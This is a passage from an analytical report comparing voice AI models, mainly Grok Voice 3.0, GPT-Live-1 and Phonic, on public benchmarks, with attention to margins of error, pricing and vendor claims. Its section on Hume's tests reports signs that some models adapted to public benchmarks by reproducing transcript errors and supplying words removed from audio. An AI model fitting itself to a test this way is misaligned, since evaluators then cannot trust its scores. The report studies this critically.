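These margins cover chance variation between calls but not the choice of test scenarios, which may be the larger problem for task success. Only 15 Arena scenarios have tools. If the eligible calls are spread evenly across them, a model that fails one scenario every time loses 6.7 points from its Task Success Rate, nearly as much as the 7.4 points by which GPT-Live-1 trailed Grok.

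One badly handled scenario could therefore explain nearly all of that gap. GPT-Live-1 may regularly leave out a field that one tool requires, which a developer could fix with a sentence in the instructions. The failures could equally be spread across all fifteen scenarios. Outsiders can't tell, because Artificial Analysis hasn't published results for individual scenarios. Without those 6.7 points, Grok's lead over OpenAI would shrink to about two points, roughly the margin of error.

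The calculation also treats the four scores as independent, although preference and task success come from the same conversations. A caller who notices that a booking has failed may also vote against the model, so one bad call can lower both scores. This would make the true margin of error a little wider. The τ-Voice margin, however, is probably too wide for comparing models, because they all attempt the same 278 tasks, and some are so easy or so hard that the result hardly varies between runs.

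It is also unclear whether Artificial Analysis tested the same version of Grok Voice 3.0 that was released to the public. The model had an Elo rating and a Task Success Rate on the day of its release, so paid participants must have talked to it before SpaceXSI announced it. There is no record of whether Artificial Analysis later retested the public version under its mystery shopper policy. Grok's reasoning, τ-Voice and task success scores were the same in late November as in October, which is consistent with either a retest that confirmed them or no retest.

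The Elo rating provides a little evidence about the public version, since it kept changing after the release. If that version had been much worse to talk to, new votes should have lowered Grok's rating relative to its rivals' ratings. By late November, Grok had fallen by 17 points, while GPT-Live-1 had fallen by 35 and Gemini by 30. But the rating still includes the older calls, so it would have been slow to show a problem.

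### Models without an index score

Grok was first among the models that Artificial Analysis could rank. Only 22 of the 47 entries on the mid-November leaderboard had an index score, because the others lacked a valid result on at least one component.

Many of the unranked entries are old or weak models that would not have outranked Grok. The main exception is StepAudio 3 Realtime, which beat Grok on both Big Bench Audio (99.7%) and Full Duplex Bench (98.9%) but had no τ-Voice score or Arena results. Under the June formula, it would have needed only 68.5% on τ-Voice to tie Grok. Under the October formula, it would have needed to average about 82.6 across τ-Voice, preference and task success, where Grok averaged 83.0.

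That would be difficult for a model that takes 8.83 seconds to begin answering the reasoning questions. If it is nearly as slow on ordinary calls, few participants are likely to prefer it. Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime also beat Grok on reasoning, with 98.7%, but has no index score because it lacks a τ-Voice result. It completed only 62.0% of its live tasks, so even a perfect τ-Voice result would have left it below the first-place score of 86.9.

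## Speed, price and tests outside the index, autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis measures speed and price but doesn't count them towards the index. In its announcement, SpaceXSI advertised "class-leading latency at under one second" and a lower cost than other frontier models. The table shows Artificial Analysis's figures from mid-November.

| Model | Time to first audio | Cost per hour of input audio |
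|---|---|---|
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | $4.80 |
| Grok Voice 2.0 | 0.70 s | $4.80 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 1.34 s | $5.83 |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 1.24 s | $4.47 |
| GPT-Realtime-2.1 (High) | 1.21 s | $10.75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 1.35 s | $3.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s | $0.84 |
| Eleven Realtime v1 Max | 0.57 s | $4.80 |

### Grok's speed and the 40% claim

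Grok Voice 3.0 began its answers about half a second sooner than the leading OpenAI and Google models, which would save about eight seconds over a call with 15 replies. Grok Voice 2.0 and ElevenLabs' Eleven Realtime v1 Max were even faster. Response times under a second were common, with half of the 22 ranked models achieving them, but Grok Voice 3.0's closest OpenAI and Google rivals on the index all took more than 1.2 seconds.

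According to Riley, SpaceXSI also said that Grok reached first audio about 40% faster than GPT-Live-1 on τ-Voice. That figure may come from Big Bench Audio, where Grok's 0.81 seconds is 39.6% less than GPT-Live-1's 1.34, and SpaceXSI may have presented it alongside the two models' τ-Voice scores. A Chinese news report by 杨 (2026), *SpaceXAI 发布 Grok Voice 3.0*, fits that reading, since it describes the claim as similar performance on τ-Voice with 40% less delay. If that reading is right, the 40% comes from spoken puzzles that need no tools, and Grok's advantage on a real service call could be larger or smaller.

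### Is Grok cheaper than its rivals?

Grok costs 18% less per hour than GPT-Live-1 with Astra and less than half as much as GPT-Realtime-2.1 at high effort. But Google's Extended Thinking model costs 27% less than Grok, and GPT-Live-1 with Sol is also slightly cheaper. The standard Gemini 3.8 Live, which did well on the Arena's simple tasks, costs less than a fifth as much as Grok. SpaceXSI's cost claim holds against OpenAI's highest-scoring model but not against Google's. According to 杨's summary, SpaceXSI compared Grok's cost only to those of GPT-Live-1 with Astra and GPT-Realtime-2.1.

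Riley instead gives the cost per Big Bench Audio task, which was about 2.5 cents on Grok, 3 cents on GPT-Live-1 and 5.5 cents on GPT-Realtime-2.1. Each task is one spoken puzzle, so these figures are not the price of resolving a customer's problem.

The costs per task and per hour appear to be the same costs in different units. For each of the three models, dividing the cost per task by the cost per hour gives 18 to 19 seconds of audio, a plausible length for one question. A question of that length would cost about 1.8 cents on Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, so switching units doesn't make Grok cheaper than Google's model.

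The price comparison could change on real calls, because SpaceXSI charges a flat eight cents a minute, while the price of GPT-Live-1 also depends on how much work its backend does. A complicated refund probably needs more backend work per minute than a short puzzle, which would make OpenAI's model more expensive. At Artificial Analysis's rates, a five-minute call would cost about 40 cents on Grok, 49 cents on GPT-Live-1 with Astra and 29 cents on Extended Thinking. One extra transfer to a human agent would probably cost more than the savings from several calls, so for many businesses the success rate matters more than the price.

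SpaceXSI charges the same for Grok Voice 3.0 as for Grok Voice 2.0, but the price has risen since the spring. Both versions cost 60% more than Grok Voice 1.0, which Artificial Analysis lists at $3.00 an hour.

### How EVA-Bench scores a call

SpaceXSI also reported a result from EVA-Bench, an open-source test by the business software company ServiceNow. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) describes 213 scenarios in which a simulated caller phones a voice agent. ServiceNow's *EVA-Bench Data 2.0* divides them into 50 about airline bookings, 80 about company IT support and 83 about human resources in healthcare.

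In an airline scenario, the simulated caller might need a new flight that leaves before 10pm and costs no more than a set amount. The caller has a personality and a decision tree that determines which of the agent's alternatives it accepts. As in τ-Voice, the software compares the final database with the one correct result.

This simulated caller receives the agent's speech through a speech recogniser, unlike the customer in τ-Voice, so a badly slurred price can mislead it. The software also checks every call for mistakes by the simulated caller and reruns any call that contains one. In a check of four systems, it reran 12% of the calls.

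Each call gets two verdicts, one for accuracy and one for the caller's experience. Each verdict is based on three measures, and the agent must reach the minimum on all three to pass.

| Verdict | Measure | What the agent has to do | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Task completion | Leave the database in exactly the right state | 1.0 |
| Accuracy | Faithfulness | Stick to the policies, the tool results and what the caller said | 0.5 |
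| Accuracy | Speech fidelity | Say codes, dates and amounts correctly | 0.95 |
| Experience | Turn-taking | Avoid interruptions and long silences | 0.8 |
| Experience | Conversation progression | Move towards a solution without repeating itself | 0.5 |
| Experience | Conciseness | Keep its answers short enough to follow by ear | 0.5 |

An agent that rebooks the right flight but reads out the wrong confirmation code fails on accuracy, though the same call could pass in τ-Voice. Language models judge faithfulness, progression and conciseness, and a model that can process audio judges speech fidelity. On all four measures, the judges agreed with human reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with one another.

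### What ServiceNow's researchers found

The paper tested seven cascaded systems, two hybrids that take in audio but use a separate speech generator, and three speech-to-speech models: GPT-Realtime-1.5, GPT Realtime Mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live. It did not test any Grok models.

None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its calls on both accuracy and experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5 came closest, with 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience. The most accurate system, a cascade built around OpenAI's GPT-5.4, passed 50% of its calls on accuracy but fewer than 1% on experience, mainly because it was slow to reply. It and two other relatively accurate cascades took more than five seconds on average to reply when they had to use a tool.

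The researchers ran each scenario five times because an agent can handle a request correctly once and fail the next time. GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed on accuracy at least once in 71% of the scenarios. They estimated that it would pass all five runs 28% of the time, by raising its pass rate on each scenario to the fifth power and averaging the results. One successful demonstration call is therefore poor evidence that the next call will go well.

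Bogavelli and colleagues also repeated 90 scenarios with a French-accented caller. The cascaded systems' task completion rate fell by an average of ten percentage points, while none of the speech-to-speech models became significantly less accurate. Accents hurt two of the three speech-to-speech models much more in Sierra's retail tests, perhaps partly because Sierra changed the callers' personalities along with their accents. EVA-Bench used only one accented voice, so its result may not apply to other French speakers, let alone other accents.

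The gap in experience between the two designs did not last long. By 23 July, ServiceNow's *NOWAI-Bench* showed a cascaded system from ElevenLabs leading on experience with 82% and another, built around GPT-5.4, leading on accuracy with 67%. Grok Voice 1.0, still under its Think Fast name, was third on both, with 59% for accuracy and 57% for experience.

### Grok Voice 3.0's 74%

Grok Voice 3.0 scored 74% for accuracy, 15 points more than Grok Voice 1.0 and 7 more than July's leader. Riley adds that no model did better on accuracy and experience combined, but gives no score for experience.

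Riley doesn't say who ran the test. ServiceNow may well have run it, since it keeps the leaderboard and Nitin Aggarwal, a senior director of product management there, praised the model's "top accuracy". But anyone can download EVA-Bench, so SpaceXSI could also have run the test and sent ServiceNow the result.

The seven-point lead over July's best system is also uncertain. That system's 95% interval ran from 62% to 72%, and a similar interval for Grok would run from about 69% to 79%, so the two would overlap. The result is still useful evidence for Grok because the test uses different tasks from the index and defines success more strictly.

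If 74% is the average over individual calls, as in the July rankings, Grok failed about one call in four. If its chance of passing were 74% on every scenario, it would pass a given scenario five times in a row only 22% of the time. That figure would be higher if some scenarios were much easier than others.

EVA-Bench also has gaps. All its scenarios are in English, its simulated callers don't systematically interrupt, and its simulated tools never fail as a company's real software might.

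### Starlink and Tesla

SpaceXSI also published figures from customer calls at Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business. It says Grok Voice answers about 20,000 calls a day and resolves roughly 70% of them without human help, and that one in four sales calls ends in a purchase. According to 杨, a single Grok agent can verify a customer's identity, diagnose faulty hardware, issue a refund and send a replacement.

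Drivers have millions of conversations a day with Grok in Tesla cars, for example to check their calendars or answer email. That volume shows the system can handle heavy use, but not how well it answers. Neither customer is independent, since SpaceX owns SpaceXSI and Musk runs Tesla. xAI also described Tesla as a "critical design partner" for its first voice agent service.

The company had published similar Starlink figures before:

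| Date | Calls a day | Support calls resolved without a person | Sales calls ending in a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Not given | 70% | 20% |
| August 2026 | Over 15,000 | Not given | Not given |
| October 2026 | About 20,000 | Roughly 70% | 25% |

The April figures come from a report on Grok Voice 1.0 by the news site TUN, and the August figure comes from Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says Grok Is Taking Over Starlink Support* (2026). The resolution rate was about the same in April and October, although Grok's τ-Voice score rose by almost 20 points between versions 1.0 and 3.0.

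The simplest explanation is that most of the calls in the October figures probably went to an earlier version, since SpaceXSI published them on the day it released Grok Voice 3.0. But Grok Voice 2.0 had also improved on version 1.0, and the rate still hadn't visibly moved. As Grok improved, Starlink may have given it harder calls, or many of the remaining calls may need a person however good the model is, for example because only staff may approve a refund.

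SpaceXSI's 70% and Grok's 71.6% on τ-Voice measure different things. τ-Voice checks the final database, while SpaceXSI counts calls resolved without human help. It's unclear how Starlink decides that a call was resolved. If it counts every call that never reached a person, the 70% would include customers who gave up and hung up.

To make its figure for resolved calls comparable with Sierra's results, Starlink would have to publish its definition of "resolved", the types of call it counted and the model version that handled them. It would also have to check a sample of calls against account records and count the customers who rang back about the same problem. Even then, Starlink's calls may be easier or harder than Sierra's. The best test would randomly assign incoming calls to Grok, a rival model or a human agent, and apply the same definition of success to all three. Starlink would need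 to test its sales figure this way too, because people who ring a sales line may already intend to buy.

### Models that hear tone but ignore it

None of the index's four components directly tests whether a model responds to a caller's tone, which is supposed to be a main advantage of speech-to-speech models. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested whether four such models made use of tone: GPT-Realtime-2, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus Realtime and Qwen3.5 Omni Flash Realtime.

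The researchers wrote three calls in which the person's words pointed to one decision and their voice to another. In the first, the model is an emergency dispatcher calling back after a dropped call, and a crying caller insists that everything is fine. In the second, it works for a bank, and a frightened customer approves an $8,400 transfer. In the third, it is recruiting volunteers for a food drive, and the person agrees in a mocking, sarcastic voice.

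Each model took each call five times, which made 60 calls. In 59 of them, it followed the words. The models ended every emergency call, signed up every sarcastic volunteer and approved all but one of the frightened customers' transfers. (The paper's own count, 119 out of 120, includes another 60 calls in which the voice matched the words.)

The models could often detect the emotion. When the researchers played the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, frightened or sarcastic, three of the four models usually answered correctly, and one of those, Qwen3.5 Omni Plus, made no mistakes. The fourth, Qwen3.5 Omni Flash, was unreliable and labelled the sincere volunteer sarcastic every time.

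Explicit instructions helped in only one of the three situations. The researchers told the models not to rely on words alone if the voice suggested danger, pressure or insincerity. The models then stopped 15 of the 20 transfers by frightened callers, but kept the line open for only one of the 20 crying callers. A bank could therefore improve its agent by adding a sentence to its instructions, but it would have to test the result.

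The study is small, and a speech generator produced all the callers' voices. But five human listeners recognised the intended emotion in every emotional clip, so the cues were clear enough for people to hear. The pattern was so consistent that more runs would be unlikely to reverse it for these four models. It is unknown whether Grok Voice 3.0 behaves the same way. Bartelds and colleagues published their prompts and the callers' opening lines, so SpaceXSI or a customer could run much the same test on it.

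Their result would be easy to miss in a test that relies on transcripts. The transcript of the emergency call shows a caller saying that nothing is wrong and a dispatcher politely ending the conversation. The judges for Task Success Rate work from transcripts and tool records, so they couldn't detect this kind of mistake. An Arena participant could hear it and vote against the model, but only if the scenario gave them a reason to sound upset.

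### Real World VoiceEQ and the case against a single score

A much larger project, Real World VoiceEQ, found the same weakness in some models. Hume AI, a voice technology company, released it in July after testing more than 40 voice models, including speech recognisers and speech generators, according to the launch post on Hugging Face. The results for speech-to-speech models are based on 48,000 human ratings. Some of these models recognised emotion very well but struggled to respond naturally, and others relied on the words and overlooked hesitation, emphasis and volume. The post doesn't name these models, and it came out three months before Grok Voice 3.0.

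Hume's technical report, *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026), argues for evaluating voice AI with a profile of separate abilities instead of a single combined score. In Hume's tests, no speech generator configuration ranked in the top five for all eight groups of abilities. Hume sells custom evaluations, so it benefits if companies decide that one public ranking isn't enough. But the argument also applies to the index, where a model that callers like can rank low because it handles complicated requests badly.

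Hume also found signs that some models had adapted to well-known public tests. Several reproduced errors in the official transcripts, and some supplied words that the testers had removed from the audio. Big Bench Audio has been public since December 2024, so models could have adapted to it too, though Hume's post doesn't mention that test.

### Other languages and other voices

The best comparison in other languages is Voice Showdown, which the data-labelling company Scale AI launched in March 2026. VentureBeat reports that it draws on thousands of conversations in more than 60 languages. In Scale's chat app, people talk to a model about whatever they like. Occasionally the app sends the same spoken request to a second model and asks the person to choose between the two answers, without showing which model gave which. It then switches them to the model they chose, which gives them a reason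 to choose carefully.

Voice Showdown ranked six speech-to-speech models: Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio, GPT-4o Audio, an early Grok Voice, Qwen 3 Omni, GPT Realtime and GPT-Realtime-1.5. The Grok model came third, or second after Scale adjusted for the length and format of the answers. It did comparatively well in Japanese and Portuguese. xAI had also reported that people in its own blind tests preferred the first Grok voice agent's pronunciation and accent to those of OpenAI's service.

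The most serious failure was answering in the wrong language. GPT-Realtime-1.5 replied in English to about 20% of requests in other languages, including Spanish and Hindi, which OpenAI officially supports. The older GPT Realtime did so about 10% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio and GPT-4o Audio about 7%. VentureBeat gives no figure for Grok.

This may explain why the two OpenAI models swap places between rankings. In the Speech Agent Arena, callers preferred GPT-Realtime-1.5 to the older GPT Realtime by 33 Elo points in mid-November. In Voice Showdown, GPT-Realtime-1.5 came last, 42 points behind the older model. The tests also differ in that Voice Showdown compares single answers, starts both at the same time to remove any advantage from speed, and rarely includes requests with one correct result. But more than a third of its comparisons are in languages other than English, so a model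 that keeps switching to English will lose votes there that it would not lose with English-speaking callers.

The choice of voice also affected the results. For one model, which Scale didn't name, the most popular voice won 30 percentage points more often than the least popular. By the Elo formula, a model that wins 65% of its votes instead of 35% against the same opponent gains about 215 points. The gap between Grok Voice 3.0 and GPT-Live-1 in October was 22 points, so their order could easily reverse for a business that picks a different voice from the one in the Arena.

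## Phonic takes first place and the index is revised, late October to December 2026

The startup Phonic released its voice model Phonic 1 on 29 October 2026, fifteen days after Grok Voice 3.0 came out. It scored 87.1 on the index, 0.2 points more than Grok. By late November a second model, Phonic 1.1, had increased the lead to 2.2 points. The table shows Artificial Analysis's figures from 26 November, with Arena Scores calculated from the published totals.

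| | Phonic 1 (High) | Phonic 1.1 (High) | Grok Voice 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to Speech Index (version 2.0) | 87.1 | 89.1 | 86.9 |
| Big Bench Audio | 98.9% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| τ-Voice | 79.9% | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| Arena Score | 77.3 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| Task Success Rate | 92.3% | 92.9% | 94.8% |
| Time to first audio | 0.61 s | 0.80 s | 0.81 s |
| Cost per hour of input audio | $4.20 | $4.20 | $4.80 |

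Phonic 1 ranked first because of its result on τ-Voice, where it completed about 23 more of the 278 tasks than Grok and passed GPT-Live-1's record of 74.5%. It ranked only eighth in caller preference, and the late-November ratings imply that about 56% of callers would choose Grok over it.

Neither Phonic model has a Full Duplex Bench score, so the June formula would have left both unranked. Phonic 1 would have needed about 88% on that test to beat Grok under the June formula. Most of the leading models score higher, so Phonic 1 might well have done so too.

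### Why 0.2 points can't separate two models

The rough method used for Grok's October lead, again assuming samples like those from August, gives a margin of error of about 1.7 points on the gap between Phonic 1 and Grok, which is about eight times the gap itself. Grok would have stayed in first place with three more correct bookings in 285 Arena calls, or with a preference rating 11 points higher. Most ratings on Artificial Analysis's first Arena leaderboard were uncertain by 27 to 30 points. On these figures, there is only about a 60% chance that Phonic 1 was really ahead.

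The order also depends on the weighting. Phonic 1 leads only if τ-Voice makes up at least 23% of the index, with the other three components sharing the rest equally. τ-Voice's actual weight is 25%. In October, τ-Voice would have needed about 67% of the weight for OpenAI to overtake Grok.

Phonic 1's lead of 8.3 percentage points on τ-Voice is about twice its margin of error, so a company with complicated support calls had some reason to prefer it, despite the near tie on the index.

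### Tool calls before the caller has finished

Phonic starts tool calls while the caller is still speaking. Suppose Joanne Mitchell asks Brightwater Dental for "Tuesday at 9:30, or if that's gone, the earliest morning you have". A model that works this way can call check_availability after "9:30" and look up the slot during the rest of her sentence, instead of waiting until she has finished. If the lookup takes one second and she talks for another two, she won't have to wait for it.

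If the caller changes her mind halfway through, an unnecessary lookup does little harm, but an early call to book_slot could leave her with two appointments. In the Arena, an extra booking that the caller didn't request counts as a failure, though Artificial Analysis's instructions to the judge make an exception if the booking software treats the second call as a change to the first. A cautious developer would allow early lookups but hold back bookings and refunds until the caller had confirmed them. It is unclear whether Phonic's models do this, but Phonic 1's 92.3% success rate suggests that premature bookings are rare, at least on simple tasks.

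The index would barely reflect the time saved, because Big Bench Audio has no tools and the simulated tools in τ-Voice respond instantly. Phonic 1's 0.61 seconds to first audio is therefore no evidence for or against the method. EVA-Bench would be a better test because it penalizes agents for long silences.

### Phonic 1.1

Phonic 1.1 was missing from the leaderboard's Chinese edition on 23 November, but Artificial Analysis listed it in English three days later. Its exact release date is unclear.

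About half of its two-point gain over Phonic 1 came from callers' preferences. Its Elo rating was 1053, the same as Grok's and 43 points above Phonic 1's. It also took 0.19 seconds longer to start speaking, but callers evidently didn't mind.

Phonic 1.1's 2.2-point lead over Grok is larger than the 1.7-point margin of error that samples the size of August's would give. But Phonic 1.1 was new to the leaderboard and had probably taken fewer calls. If its sample was as small as those for Alibaba's Qwen Audio models in August, the margin of error would be slightly over two points, about the same as the lead. Phonic 1.1 was probably ahead of Grok on these tests, but more calls could change that.

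The 26 November leaderboard had no new voice models from SpaceXSI, OpenAI or Google since October, and it no longer listed the older Grok models. Ming-3.0-audio-flash, a new model from the Chinese financial technology company Ant Group, took first place on Big Bench Audio with 99.8%. It had no index score because it had no results on the other three components.

### Version 2.1 of the index

In December, Artificial Analysis replaced version 2.0 of the index with version 2.1. The new version still weights its four components equally, and the Big Bench Audio results are unchanged. τ-Voice 2.0 replaced the original test, now called τ-Voice 1.0. The firm also refitted all the Arena results, which updated the Arena Scores and the Task Success Rates.

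The refit should make the Arena Scores easier to compare. Under version 2.0, each model kept its frozen Elo rating even though the scale drifted afterwards. If the new ratings are close to the live ones from late November, Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus would gain about 1.5 index points and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking would lose about 0.9. But the formula still uses frozen ratings, so the same problem could return as new models join.

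### What changed in τ-Voice 2.0

| | τ-Voice 1.0 | τ-Voice 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 114 retail, 114 telecom, 50 airline | 50 in each industry |
| Simulated caller | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort |
| Voices | Seven, four of them with strong accents | Two |
| Trials | The latest three, where available | Three |
| Overall score | Share of tasks completed | Average of the three industries' scores |

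As before, a model usually passes by leaving the database in the correct final state, and some tasks also check what it did or what it told the caller. Calls can last up to 40 minutes, a limit that should rarely matter because Grok Voice 1.0's calls averaged 5.6 minutes on the old test.

Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions aren't comparable and puts them on separate charts. If Grok fell from 71.6% to 65%, for example, the reason might be that the new test is harder. The totals for versions 2.0 and 2.1 of the index aren't comparable either.

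The new weighting could help models that are good at airline tasks, which made up 18% of the old test and now count for a third of the score. GPT-Realtime-2 completed 63% of the airline tasks at high effort but only 39.8% overall. If the old score was the share of all 278 tasks completed, as its definition suggests, weighting the industries equally would raise the model's score to about 44%.

Grok may benefit from the new voices. In the Sierra experiment by Ray and colleagues, accents hurt the first Grok voice agent more than they hurt its rivals, and the old test had four callers with strong accents. Artificial Analysis doesn't describe the two new voices, so it is unclear whether either has a strong accent.

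The new version also deals with mistakes by the simulated caller, which caused some of the failures in Sierra's study. In τ-Voice 2.0, if the caller contradicts its instructions, the software discards the call and reruns it, up to three times. It also reruns calls lost to technical faults.

Chance affects the scores more now that the test has fewer tasks. Three trials produce 450 calls instead of 834, so a model that passes 70% of them has a margin of error of about 4.2 percentage points, up from 3.1. GPT-Live-1 is an exception because Artificial Analysis had run it only once on the old test. Three trials on the new one would reduce its margin from about 5.1 points to 4.0 if its pass rate stayed the same.

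### GPT-Live-1's special settings

Only GPT-Live-1 gets extra instructions to delegate and a simulated caller that generates its side of the call in real time.

There is a good case for the extra instructions. With only the shared prompt, the voice model might try to work out a refund by itself, and the test would measure a setup that OpenAI advises against. A model that chooses its own tools doesn't need the extra instructions.

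But other models might also do better with instructions written for them. The most common problem in Sierra's study was verifying the caller's identity, so Grok might pass more calls if its prompt told it to read back every email address letter by letter. Small additions to a prompt can make a large difference, as Bartelds and colleagues found when they told voice models to listen for fear in bank customers' voices.

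The effect of the real-time caller is harder to judge, and Artificial Analysis doesn't explain why it uses one. In Sierra's original simulation, the software could pause the call while a language model wrote the caller's next line. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* notes that GPT-Live-1 is "not a turn-based model", and its backend can keep working during the conversation. If the backend kept working during a pause, GPT-Live-1 would get thinking time that it wouldn't have on a real call. A real-time caller would remove that advantage. It might also leave longer silences or interrupt at different moments, which could make the test easier or harder.

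The settings probably make the comparison fairer for a company choosing between finished products, but they make it less fair as a test of how well different models work from the same prompt. Artificial Analysis could measure their effect by also running GPT-Live-1 without them. It could then let every vendor add a few sentences of instructions that contain no hints about the tasks. The firm does disclose the exception beside its τ-Voice 2.0 charts.

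### Two related tests outside the index

Artificial Analysis also describes two new tests that don't count towards the index. One of them, τ-Entity, checks whether a model can take down an exact value over the phone. The model calls a customer on behalf of a clinic, garage or hotel to get one missing detail, such as a name, address or medicine. It can ask the customer to repeat or spell the answer, but has only four minutes.

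The 200 tasks cover ten kinds of value at two levels of difficulty. The model attempts each task once under normal conditions, once with heavy line noise and once with strong speech effects. It passes only if it gets the value right all three times. A model that was right 90% of the time in each condition would pass only about 73% of the tasks if its errors were independent.

This fills a gap in the Arena, where a misspelt name often doesn't count as a failure. It would also be a good test of OpenAI's claim that GPT-Live-1 has "strong alphanumeric understanding". For a clinic that identifies patients by numbers such as BD 4471 92, τ-Entity may be more useful than the index.

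The other test, τ-Banking, has 97 tasks in which the model works for a fictional bank. To answer questions about accounts, cards and payments, it must find the relevant rules among 698 documents. Artificial Analysis runs this test once per model, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about ten points.

### Does Grok still lead OpenAI and Google?

Version 2.1 scores for Grok Voice 3.0, GPT-Live-1 and Gemini 3.8 Live are not available, so it is unknown whether Grok still leads OpenAI and Google. The last known ranking, from 26 November, uses version 2.0. Phonic 1.1 was first with 89.1, followed by Phonic 1 (87.1), Grok Voice 3.0 (86.9), GPT-Live-1 with Astra (83.2) and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (82.6).

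Artificial Analysis had already labelled the customer service charts on that leaderboard "τ-Voice 2.0". But the τ-Voice scores in the table below them had not changed since mid-November, before the new label appeared, so they come from the old test.

The next table uses results on the other three components to estimate how far each rival would have to beat Grok on τ-Voice 2.0 to draw level on the index. The estimates use the late-November Elo ratings instead of the refitted ones and assume that Task Success Rates stayed the same.

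| Model | Lead over Grok needed on τ-Voice 2.0 | Lead over Grok on τ-Voice 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Phonic 1.1 (High) | 0.9 points | 11.2 points |
| Phonic 1 (High) | 6.2 points | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking (High) | 16.1 points | −3.0 points |
| GPT-Live-1 (Sol, low) | 16.3 points | −12.3 points |
| GPT-Live-1 (Astra, medium) | 19.6 points | 2.9 points |

Phonic 1.1 would stay ahead of Grok with even a small lead on the new test. OpenAI and Google would need much larger leads to catch Grok. If Grok scored 71.6% again, GPT-Live-1 with Astra would need about 91%, and Extended Thinking about 88%.

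Grok therefore probably still leads OpenAI and Google, but the order could change a lot. Grok Voice 1.0 scored 67% on Sierra's version of the old test and 52% on Artificial Analysis's, even though the tasks were the same.
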